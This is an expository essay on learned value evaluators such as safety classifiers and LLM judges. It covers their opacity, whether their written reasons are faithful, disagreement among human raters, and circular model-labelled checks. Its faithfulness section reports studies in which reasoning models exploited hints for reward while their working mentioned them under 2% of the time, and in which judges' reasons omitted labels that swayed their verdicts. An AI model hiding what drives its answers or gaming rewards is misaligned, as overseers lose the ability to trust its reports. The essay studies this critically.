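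He quotes MIRI's own writings to show that it had considered this task difficult. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares said that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would not be easy. In a talk the following year, Soares described the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He said the difficulty is getting a complicated set of values into the system's preferences, and that having them in its predictions isn't enough. In a note added to the 2007 essay in May 2024, he says the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters for what an AI has to want. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was denying a claim Barnett had never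 made.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected that a program could just as well dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. That instruction is also short, and nobody thinks it solves much of the problem. Others in the discussion found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context of the decision, whereas a language model can read the whole context and be part of the system that makes the decision. Their reply is convincing when the model is used as an evaluator, because people can consult it about each of a million messages, which they couldn't do by phoning strangers. But Bensinger's point was about whether consulting the model would make a powerful system act on the model's advice.

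A year later, Barnett said he had been careless with his language and restated the point in terms of behaviour. In the older thought experiments, systems carried out an instruction literally, with disastrous results. He wrote that current language models usually do what the user meant.

The quotations settle part of the historical question, and they support both sides. MIRI's technical agenda says that a system must pursue the intended goals as well as work them out, and Yudkowsky says this was always the argument. But the same agenda calls writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", and Soares expected that extracting preferences would also be difficult. MIRI researchers also acknowledged that they had not expected AI to handle language this well so early.

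The agenda then compares intentions with pictures of cats. It argues that programming a rule to recognise cats is implausibly hard, but that people can build a system that learns to recognise them from examples, and that the same might work for values. This is the basic argument for learned evaluators. GPT-4 is evidence that the learning approach went further and faster than MIRI had expected, but not that anybody could have written the rule, so the 2007 essay's point about hand-written wishes stands.

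Neither side measured how faithful GPT-4's verdicts were. Barnett relied on the experience of talking to it and finding its answers reasonable. That is evidence that it agrees with people on the kinds of question they tend to ask, but it is little evidence of responsiveness or discrimination, since the names evaluator would also have seemed reasonable to people in the office. An evaluator only has to give correct verdicts, which other parts of the system can act on, so Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting values and having them is not an objection to using a model as an evaluator. Soares raised a doubt that does apply when he argued that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not amount to identifying what is worth pursuing with great power. A function can be right about every case that people think to ask about and still be wrong about the unfamiliar outcomes that a powerful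 system would find if it searched for the highest score.

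## Ways in which a learned evaluator is opaque

If people could read how an evaluator reaches its verdicts, they might foresee its failures on unfamiliar cases. Reading the uHelp formula was enough to reveal that it was reversed, but reading a learned evaluator is seldom enough to find its faults. "Opaque" has several senses, though, and an evaluator can be opaque in some of them but not others.

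Someone inspecting an evaluator may want to know its standard (what its makers told it to apply), its origin (whose labels and texts shaped it), its process (what drives a particular verdict), or its scope (the cases on which it is reliable).

| | Hand-written property | Trained classifier | Judge with a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The formula, readable in full | Instructions or a constitution, which the classifier usually never receives | The policy, readable in full, plus whatever the model already understands by its words |
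| Origin | The formula's author | The raters, or the models that replaced them, and the texts they labelled | The policy's author, and the mostly unpublished texts and ratings behind the model |
| Process | Anyone can redo the calculation | Too many weights for anyone to follow | Too many weights for anyone to follow, though the judge may write reasons |
| Scope | The list of recorded facts reveals what the formula ignores | Mostly unknown before testing | The policy can state where it applies, but where the model is reliable is mostly unknown before testing |

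In the invented prompt about Ana, anyone can read the definition of "fair", but nobody can tell from it how the model will reach its verdict or whether her broken wrist will affect it. The model may not even apply that definition, since Mishra and colleagues' models seldom followed a codebook that gave familiar labels new definitions.

The origin of an evaluator's standards has become harder to trace since models began labelling data for other models. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained on about 2.5 million texts and 600,000 samples that include images. Where an item had no usable label, several open-weight models judged it, and the developers kept it only if the models agreed. On an internal set with human labels, this panel told safe from unsafe with over 90% accuracy. To find out whose idea of harm the safeguard follows, one would have to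 trace how the panel's models learned to judge harm, and much of that depends on other companies' training data.

Secrecy and complexity are separate sources of opacity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps private. If a company kept a one-line formula secret, outsiders would know as little about it as they do about a network. They could understand the formula once it was published, but publishing a network's weights would still leave its process too complicated to follow.

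### The argument from explicitness

A critic of learned evaluators can argue that they add opacity and nothing else:

1. To ground a value term is to make explicit what satisfies it.
2. A learned evaluator does not make this explicit.
3. So it moves the undefined term into the model instead of defining it.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "ground" means. In a broad sense, grounding a term means fixing which situations satisfy it, and a trained network does this as definitely as a formula does. In a narrower sense, closer to Montes and Sierra's explicit goals, grounding a term means stating a condition for it. The premise is then true by definition, but the argument is only about how to use a word. A more useful question is what people lose when nobody has stated the condition.

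Courts routinely apply value terms without stating everything that satisfies them. An American jury in a negligence case decides whether a driver took "reasonable care". It usually gives no reasons, and courts rarely let anyone question jurors about their discussion. In 1964 Potter Stewart, a justice of the US Supreme Court, declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote "I know it when I see it". Nine years later the court adopted a three-part test for obscenity, but one part depends on what the average person would find by "contemporary community standards", which the jury has to work out.

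Few people consider a jury's finding of negligence meaningless, and they accept it partly because of the legal safeguards around the jury. Lawyers can question jurors before the trial and exclude those who seem biased. The judge's instructions are on record, and an appeal court can order a new trial if they misstate the law. Judges who decide cases themselves usually have to give reasons, and a judge who takes a bribe can go to prison.

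A learned evaluator has no such accountability unless people create it. A company can let users appeal to a person, and a law can make the company liable for wrong verdicts, but the model has no career or liberty to lose. The model is easier to examine than a jury in one respect, because a tester can submit the same case a thousand times with one fact changed. A value term can therefore be applied responsibly without explicit criteria. But explicit criteria make verdicts easier to predict, dispute and correct, and anyone who gives them up needs other ways to achieve this.

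The second premise is true of a classifier but only partly true of a judge, whose policy may spell out a good deal. Hand-written properties also leave something undefined. The uHelp property p1 counts offers, and somebody has to decide whether "I might be free on Friday" is one. Two members could settle that quickly, but nobody can read from a network's weights which excuses it classifies as good. So the critic is right that learned evaluators leave more undefined, but opacity is not the only difference, because a judge can respond to an injury that the log has no column for.

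An explicit condition is especially useful for showing people what would reverse a decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The rules exclude applicants with net assets above $100,000 and, separately, applicants who own a suitable home. The family is excluded on both grounds. A language model given the rules and the application explained that the family's assets were too high. That is true, but if the family gets its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will still be rejected because of the home.

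Arunkumar examined seven rule systems, covering welfare benefits, student aid and access to computer systems. Because the rules are explicit, he could calculate when an applicant who acted on a true explanation of a refusal would still be refused. Acting on an explanation can succeed only if the facts it cites include at least one from every set of facts that suffices for a refusal. In six of the systems, at least 95% of the possible refusals with several independent reasons could not be overcome by acting on any single reason. Twenty language models then explained a sample of refusals with several independent reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that named one true reason completely, 37% cited facts that the applicant could not succeed by acting on. The sample gave every possible combination of facts the same chance of selection, so the figure for real applicants may differ.

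Nobody can list the sets of facts that suffice for a learned evaluator's verdict. Its explanation could be just as incomplete, and no similar calculation would reveal this.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She wants designers to use models that people can understand directly, rather than add a second model to explain an opaque one.

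Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts in columns. The COMPAS program for scoring defendants requires more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. The long COMPAS questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. When Rudin helped to forecast failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models exposed faulty data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the forecasts much more than changing the algorithm did.

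Rudin's other main argument is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong about some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation can also match the black box's verdicts but misdescribe how it reaches them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history in a way that a linear model cannot capture.

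Osman's study with the Barcelona doctors is close to what Rudin recommends, since its algorithm is meant to learn formulas that people can read. Rudin's case is weaker for much of the material that learned evaluators judge. A private message has no labelled fields for consent or emergency, so a person or model must first extract those facts, and that step may involve most of the judgement about privacy. Rudin concedes that readability is harder to define for images, where deep learning has large advantages, but argues that designers can still build some of it in. She also allows that some field might need a complete black box, but says she had not encountered such a field.

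The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining how it works. He drew on medicine, where opaque decisions are common but doctors can still check the results. This argument works best where outcomes show whether a decision was right. Doctors can see whether a patient recovers, but a verdict about fairness can usually be checked only against human judgment.

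### Whether written reasons reveal the process

A language-model judge can explain its verdicts in ordinary language, so it seems to offer an alternative to both a formula and a black box. Researchers have tested such explanations by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it when explaining its answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews early tests of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models some prompts that included a suggested answer attributed to an expert, and others in which the correct answers to the worked examples followed a pattern. Both changes influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out extended working before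 they answer, by adding one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer. After a model learned in training to exploit such hints for reward, its working mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The lowest rates in the earlier study are therefore not typical of all reasoning models.

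The figures depend on how one counts. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who gets only a verdict and a short reason from a judge is like a reader who sees only the final answer.

Those experiments used exam questions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested judges directly, following up a finding in *The Silent Judge* (2025) that judges' reasons rarely mention a planted cue. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels.

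When Claude 3 Haiku compared stories, swapping the date labels changed how often it chose the first text by 71 percentage points, so at least 71 of its 100 verdicts depended on the label. None of its reasons mentioned the date. GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 points, and its reasons didn't mention the date either. Averaged over all labels and models, judges mentioned the label in 10% of their reasons for the factual answers and 2% for the stories. These averages somewhat overstate how often judges left out a label that affected their verdicts, because they include labels, such as the author's gender, that had hardly any effect.

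A judge may mention a factor in its reasons without that factor having influenced its verdict. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for the factual answers, although swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points overall. Marioriyad and colleagues also had the judge write its verdict before its reason, so the written reason could not have guided the verdict. A judge that reasons first might do better, but the results for reasoning models suggest that it would still leave out some of what influenced its verdict.

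In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open-weight judges two paraphrases of the same summary and, in one condition, false labels attributing one to a language model and the other to older software. When the verdict was the same with and without labels, the explanations still differed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That seems too high, because under their formula the two explanations would need a strongly negative similarity score, which is rare for texts about the same summaries. The number may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define. Either way, a judge can give very different reasons for the same choice between nearly identical texts.

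A language-model judge's written reasons are still useful as arguments, because readers can check them without knowing what caused the verdict. Suppose the model flags the newsletter item about the village dentist and writes that he asked the staff to keep his treatment secret. The staff can check their notes to see whether he did. An appeal court likewise reviews a judge's stated reasons without knowing what led to the ruling. Readers can catch a false or irrelevant reason this way, but not an influence that the reasons omit.

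*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested whether language models could save work by checking the rationales for a classifier's predictions of case outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Software extracted passages as the rationale for each prediction, and language models rated whether the passages were sufficient and supported the outcome. When the models had examples of a legal expert's comments, their agreement with the expert mostly reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. The study used only 30 documents, so the confidence intervals were too wide to rely on even that level of agreement.

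### Partial remedies

Several techniques make a learned evaluator less opaque without replacing it, but none reveals whose labels shaped the model. Outsiders can learn that only if the developer publishes its data or describes how it produced the data.

A developer can break a value into narrower questions, as Dong and colleagues do with their rubrics. This makes more of the standard explicit. It also reveals a little of the process, because a reader can see which question decided the verdict. Narrower questions can also improve accuracy. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard was more accurate when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time.

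But the questions have to be narrow. Tapwal and colleagues told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then padded one of two equivalent summaries with redundant text. The padded summary's share of the verdicts rose by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 when judges were asked only to choose the better summary. Including conciseness evidently did not prevent this. Words like "completeness" need interpretation almost as much as "fairness" does, so each criterion gives a judge another chance to reward length.

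The rise fell to between 0 and 2 points when the judges first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and were then told to score the summaries from those notes alone. Readers can compare the notes with the scores, so they can see part of the process. However, the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print leaves the summaries and labels in view, so only the instruction stops the judge from using them. They tested small models on summaries and reported no confidence intervals, and their results don't show that the method works as well for privacy or harm.

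Another remedy requires the judge to cite the clause that a case violates, so that somebody who disagrees with the verdict knows which sentence to dispute. The citation reveals how the judge reached its verdict only if the judge relied on that clause. *LPG* tested whether safeguard models rely on the written rules by taking conversations that broke a policy, deleting only the rules they broke, and asking the models to judge again. Every conversation was now permitted. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should not change any verdict, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%.

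The safeguard that *LPG* proposes must give the number of each violated rule. To save time, it replaces most of its written reasoning with about ten internal vectors that nobody can read as text. It reaches an average accuracy of 84.5% and runs about 11 times faster than a small reasoning model. Users can see which rules it cites, but they have less written reasoning to explain why.

The Ant Group safeguard also names the rule that a case triggers. Its training data include the same content under different rules, labeled according to each rule. When testers changed the rules at run time, its accuracy was 74.15%, compared with 64.65% for a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Citing rules and training on changed rules evidently help, but about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

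Neuro-symbolic classifiers combine a trained model with explicit rules or definitions. *Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) defines each of ten values and violations, such as care and cheating, by a set of roles, 51 on average. A role is a part that something can play in a situation, such as "suspect" or "perpetrator". A sentence satisfies a value to the extent that its fragments fill the value's roles. In a simplified example from the paper, fairness consists only of the roles "suspect" and "charges". A sentence about a man going to prison on some charges would then satisfy fairness, even if the charges were false. Because the definition is readable, a reader can notice this problem at once.

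Lazzari and colleagues tested the definitions on sentences that a language model wrote from examples of each value. Only 30% of the sentences fitted the intended value best, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten values. Care and degradation also tended to score high together. Because the definitions are readable, the researchers could suggest a cause, namely that different values share many roles. But people did not label the data, and the researchers could not be sure that each sentence expressed the intended value. With this method, the standard and the last step of the process can be inspected, but the earlier step, in which a language model decides that "the man" is a suspect, is as opaque as before.

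Probing examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers that judges scored from 1 to 10. A note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. They recorded the model's activations with and without the cue and estimated the direction in which the cue shifted them. Adding a shift in that direction while the model read an answer without the cue reproduced the biased scoring, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score close to normal. Shifts of the same size in random directions had less than about a tenth of the effect.

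A probe based on these directions predicted when a cue would lower a score by at least one point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three sets of questions not used in training. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random case with a lowered score above a random case without one, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model given only the text reached 0.63. The probe therefore reduces the opacity of process, and also of scope, because it identifies particular cases where the judge is likely to go wrong.

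Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to move the scores, and leave open whether it is usually involved when the judge gives a biased score. They also built the probe knowing which cues they had planted, so the method can't be expected to find an influence that nobody has thought of, such as a privacy judge's scores depending mainly on whether names appear. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which they had for three open-weight models but not for GPT-4.1, which they also tested as a judge. Most customers who rent a judge from a company lack this access.

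## Disagreement among the people who set the standard

Even if people could follow every step of an evaluator's process, they could call a verdict wrong only by treating some other verdict as correct. An engineer can check a thermometer against a better one, but to check an evaluator of harm or fairness, she needs verdicts from people, who disagree about what is harmful or fair.

Suppose a football forum wants to remove harmful messages. It asks 100 raters about the message "Somebody ought to teach that referee a lesson", and 60 call it harmful while 40 do not. Whether an evaluator flags the message or passes it, at least 40 raters will disagree with the verdict. If a tester compares each verdict with that of one rater chosen at random, no evaluator, however well engineered, can score above 60% on average on messages that divide people like this.

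### Why raters disagree

| Cause | How it could divide the raters | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Some raters skim the message or click the wrong button | Repeated items, fewer unreliable raters, more ratings |
| Missing facts | Only some raters know that a fan assaulted this referee last week | The facts, or permission to answer "cannot tell" |
| A vague definition | The instructions count threats as harm, but leave open whether a wish for punishment is a threat | A clearer definition and a new round of rating |
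| A difference in values | Some raters care more about fans' freedom to vent, others about referees' safety | A decision about whose verdict counts, or separate standards |

Majority voting works well against carelessness. If five raters each mislabel 10% of messages, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1%. Voting does little about the other causes. Raters who lack the same fact can all be wrong together, like the city raters who did not know that the village had only one dentist. Raters who interpret a vague definition differently are answering different questions, so combining their votes does not answer either one.

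A tester can separate the causes of disagreement by changing one thing at a time. She can show raters the same message a month later and see whose answers change. She can also tell all the raters about the assault, then tell them that a wish for punishment counts as a threat, and see who changes their verdict at each step. Any disagreement that remains is probably about values.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, tested how well people agree when they judge by somebody else's stated values. They collected 345 dilemmas, such as a doctor's choice of who receives a kidney, and described characters who weigh the competing considerations in different ways. Three students who did not know the intended answers then said whether each character would find an action acceptable, and their average kappa was 0.985. People who would disagree about a dilemma can apparently agree on what follows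 from a stated set of priorities. But the researchers had revised the descriptions to make the answers clear, so agreement on ordinary cases would probably be lower.

Discussion can also raise agreement. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) had five researchers label the values expressed in conversations used to train chatbots. After several rounds of discussion about a shared list of values, the five labelled the same 200 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. This measure is like kappa but works for any number of raters. The team then used its 6,501 labels as "ground truth" to train a classifier. The discussion may have cleared up vague definitions or led the researchers to adopt one person's view, and alpha would be high either way.

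### What to do with a 60/40 split

Suppose 50 of the forum's raters are referees and 50 are spectators. Of these, 45 referees consider the message harmful, but only 15 spectators do. The forum could train its classifier on the majority label, on the 60/40 split, or on a separate label for each group.

The majority label records the message simply as harmful. A score of 0.6 would add 0.51 to the training loss and a score of 0.99 only 0.01, so training pushes the score towards 1. The label leaves out the views of the other 40 people, so it doesn't show that the vote was close. It also depends on who is recruited. If the forum had hired 20 referees and 80 spectators, and each group had voted in the same proportions as before, only 42 of the 100 people (18 referees and 24 spectators) would have called the message harmful, and the majority label would have been "harmless".

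To train on the split, the forum replaces the label 1 in the loss with 0.6:

loss = −[ 0.6 × log s + 0.4 × log(1 − s) ]

This is lowest when the score s is 0.6. The classifier now learns how divided the raters were, and the forum can send close cases to a moderator. But the classifier still doesn't learn who voted which way, because 30 referees and 30 spectators would have produced the same 0.6. The forum also has to decide eventually whether to remove the message, and if it removes everything above 0.5, the result for this message is again the majority's verdict.

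With separate standards, the classifier learns a score of 0.9 for referees and 0.3 for spectators. The two verdicts match 45 referees and 35 spectators, or 80 raters instead of 60, but they still contradict five referees and 15 spectators. The forum also now has two conflicting answers about whether to remove a single message, and each standard is learned from half as many labels. Somebody also has to choose the groups. If the forum had divided its raters by age, each half might have split 60/40, and two standards would have matched no more raters than one.

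### Who the raters are

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated how toxic posts were. More conservative raters, and raters who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. An engineer could correct for raters who are stricter about everything by moving a threshold, but these raters were more lenient about one kind of post and stricter about another, so no single threshold would make their labels match other people's.

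Lora Aroyo and colleagues released the DICES dataset in 2023 so that others could study this variation in judgements of chatbot safety. The dataset keeps each rater's individual ratings, rather than one label per conversation, along with the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. One part of it has more than a hundred ratings for each conversation.

In a newer study, *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) asked 112 people in seven countries how far they agreed with 56 values in settings where people use AI, such as health care and education, and put the same questions to five language models. DeepSeek-R1's answers matched those of the German participants with an F1 of 0.685 and those of the Indian participants with an F1 of 0.255. All five models scored lowest for India. The F1 scores may exaggerate the gap. Shen and colleagues coded disagreement with a value as 1, and F1 normally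 measures success on the answers with that code, so a country whose participants rejected few values would tend to score low. By a second measure, the distance between people's and models' ratings, DeepSeek-R1 was also further from the Indian participants than from the German ones. With only 16 participants per country, the study is weak evidence about what Indians or Germans in general think, but it does show how much a model's apparent agreement with "human values" can depend on which people a tester asks.

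### When more than one answer is reasonable

A single rater may also think that reasonable people could call the message about the referee either harmful or harmless, but if the form has only two buttons, she has to press one. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes such cases to missing context and poorly defined concepts, either of which can leave a question without a single correct answer.

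Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare forced choice, in which a rater picks one answer, with "response sets", in which she marks every answer she considers reasonable. They prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable. The forum's 60/40 vote, for example, could come from 60 raters who accept only "harmful" and 40 who accept only "harmless". It could also come from 30 who accept only "harmful", 10 who accept only "harmless", and 60 who accept both and divide evenly when forced to choose. In the second case, 90 raters would accept "harmful" and 70 would accept "harmless".

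Forcing raters and judges to choose one answer can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose a forum wants to remove every message that could reasonably count as harmful. Its raters agree that 40 of 100 messages are harmful and 40 are harmless, and they consider both answers reasonable for the other 20. When forced to choose, they call those 20 harmless. Judge A agrees with the raters about which messages are harmful, harmless or ambiguous, but calls the ambiguous ones harmful when forced to choose. Judge B gets 10 of the 80 clear messages wrong and considers the other 20 plainly harmless. Under forced choice, Judge A matches the raters on 80 messages and Judge B on 90. If the judges can mark both answers, Judge A makes the right removal decision on all 100 messages and Judge B on only 70.

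Guerdan and colleagues found similar reversals when they tested commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges under forced choice. But when they used response sets and compared decisions about which comments to suppress, Claude was 30% less consistent with the human raters than Mistral Small, which had ranked seventh under forced choice. In the published version, which covers nine models, they report that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

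The human side of this comparison is simulated, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed a probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the judges. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the judges' values ran from about 0.1 to 0.53. The experiments therefore show that models resolve doubtful cases differently, and that this could mislead someone choosing a judge. How often it does depends on how real raters resolve those cases. Researchers could measure this by asking people to rate the same items with both forced choices and response sets. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges nearly as well as with complete response sets.

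Their simplest advice is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to handle the doubtful cases. A moderator might remove them, while a researcher estimating how common toxicity is might count them separately.

A judge given an "ambiguous" option may not use it properly. In Lee and colleagues' dilemmas, models could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". When a character gave equal weight to both sides, the right answer was "ambiguous". GPT-5 chose it only 24% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 51%, and Mistral-123B, the best of the 14 models, 63%. When the character had doubts but favoured one side, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time. Such a judge would mark far fewer of a forum's messages as doubtful than the forum's raters did.

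### Three models and one rulebook

If vague definitions cause much of the disagreement, a long and detailed text should reduce it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They gave the complete spec to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models complied with it. The responses were to user requests designed to bring two values into conflict, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice.

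Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42. Part of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses and o3 flagged 35.5%, so they had to disagree on at least 12.6%. They disagreed on about 32%, so each must also have flagged many responses that the other passed.

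Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of these disagreements came from different readings of the text. In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude flagged it as unreliable because it left out established theories. The document requires factual accuracy but evidently leaves unclear whether an omission can violate that requirement.

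In another case, the chatbot explained a simplified method for assessing loan applications. o3 classified this as financial advice that needed a disclaimer, while Claude classified it as an educational example that did not. A definition of "advice" would probably settle this disagreement. A third user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini accepted the refusal under a provision that lets the model push back in the user's interest. Claude rejected it on the grounds that users may have their own material transformed. Clearer wording alone cannot settle this one, because somebody first has to decide whether respect for the testimony outweighs the family's right to adapt it.

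The results depended heavily on how many judges had to flag a response. In the scenarios where OpenAI's five models differed most in their behaviour, all five broke the rules in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to flag each response, and in 49.4% if one judge was enough. Since the scenarios were built to cause conflict, neither figure applies to ordinary conversations. The researchers did not have a panel of people read the same document and judge the same responses, so the judge models may disagree more or less than careful human readers would.

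### Criteria that change during grading

Writing a better definition before collecting verdicts assumes that people know what they want before they see any cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build tests for a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks for a thumbs up or down on sample outputs, and selects automatic tests that fit those grades.

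Participants changed their criteria as they graded. They redefined some and added or dropped others, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Several went back to change earlier grades. One participant, while grading, discovered rules that were not in the model's instructions. Another said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first. Participants had to grade examples to find out what criteria they needed for grading.

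Nine volunteers recruited on Twitter are a small sample, and picking names out of tweets is very different from judging fairness. But value terms seem at least as likely to produce drift, because their boundaries are less definite. The meaning of fairness in uHelp, for instance, changed after its developers met a second community.

A standard fixed in advance therefore risks preserving somebody's first thoughts. Drift also complicates the test for carelessness, because a rater who answers differently about the same message a month later may have learned something. Yet a standard that keeps changing is useless for measurement. If the forum revised its definition of harm whenever the evaluator got a case wrong, the evaluator would soon have a perfect score without having improved. A sensible compromise is to let raters grade a trial batch, revise the definition, fix a dated version, and have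 them grade the trial batch again. The forum can then test evaluators against that version on fresh messages, and any later revision requires a new test.

### When a model supplies the labels and checks the result

Engineers can avoid disagreement among people by letting a language model write the labels. Suppose a model labels messages as harmful or harmless, and its labels match careful human raters' labels on 90% of messages. Engineers train a classifier on the model's labels, then use the same model to check it. The classifier agrees with the model on 98% of messages, so its measured accuracy is 98%. Its accuracy against the human raters is between 88% and 92%.

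The check cannot detect the labelling model's mistakes. It counts a classifier's corrections of those mistakes as errors, so a classifier that agreed with the human raters on every message would score only 90%. A second model from the same family is a better check only where its mistakes differ from the first model's, and models from one developer are often trained on similar data. Even models from different companies may share errors, for the reason Jacobs and Wallach gave in discussing the COMPAS scores.

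Published work often contains part of this circle. For example, GPT-4 generated ValuePilot's training data and checked it before people reviewed it. In the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 4 Opus helped write the scenarios, wrote the rubrics that ranked possible answers, and used them to classify the answers of 12 models, including its own. o3 was one of the judges of compliance and one of the five models judged. The majority vote limited o3's influence, since it could not pass its own responses unless another company's model agreed.

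Independent human judgments can prevent this circularity. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the actions, arguments and character descriptions in their dilemmas, and also tested GPT-4o on them. But people revised the drafts, and the three students who answered the questions did not know the intended answers. The familiar style may still have made the dilemmas easier for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did not determine which answers were correct.

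### One public standard or several

One argument for a single standard is that many decisions affect everyone at once. The football forum must either keep the message about the referee or remove it. If the forum publishes one definition of harm, users can find out beforehand what is allowed, and the forum can treat two people who post the same words alike. Users who appeal a decision can also refer to that definition.

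The best reply is that a single standard can make the same people lose every time. With 20 referees and 80 spectators among the raters, the majority would pass this message and probably every similar one, even though only the referees have reason to fear the consequences. Publishing the standard would not make it fairer to the referees. But this is mainly an objection to setting the standard by counting votes. The forum could hear both groups and adopt a single rule that gives more weight to the people a message targets.

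The case for several standards is strongest when communities live apart. uHelp's single mothers had no reason to adopt the older community's meaning of fairness, and each group could use its own meaning without affecting the other. A language-model judge could apply a separate definition for each group, but a method that learns one grounding for a whole society would have to override one group's meaning.

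However, a group's standard can affect people outside the group. If a forum let the raters in Sap and colleagues' studies who held racist beliefs set its standard of toxicity, it would tend to permit anti-Black language and remove posts in African American English. Raters may disagree because their values differ, but that does not mean their verdicts deserve equal weight.

Separate standards therefore suit decisions that affect only the people who share a standard, but the football forum needs a single rule. It can still store the individual votes with each label. A moderator reviewing an appeal could then see that 40 of 100 raters would have kept the message, and that most of those 40 were spectators.

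## Measured errors of classifiers and judges

Once a forum has decided whose verdicts count, it can measure how often an evaluator disagrees with those verdicts. Most published tests of judges concern the general quality of answers, such as which of two chatbot replies is better or which solution to a problem is correct. Fewer concern harm or any other value, and a judge with a small error on quality may still have a large one on values.

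### Agreement that looks better than it is

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments of answer quality from 21 language models in March and April 2026, using three English benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which people chose between two chatbots' answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

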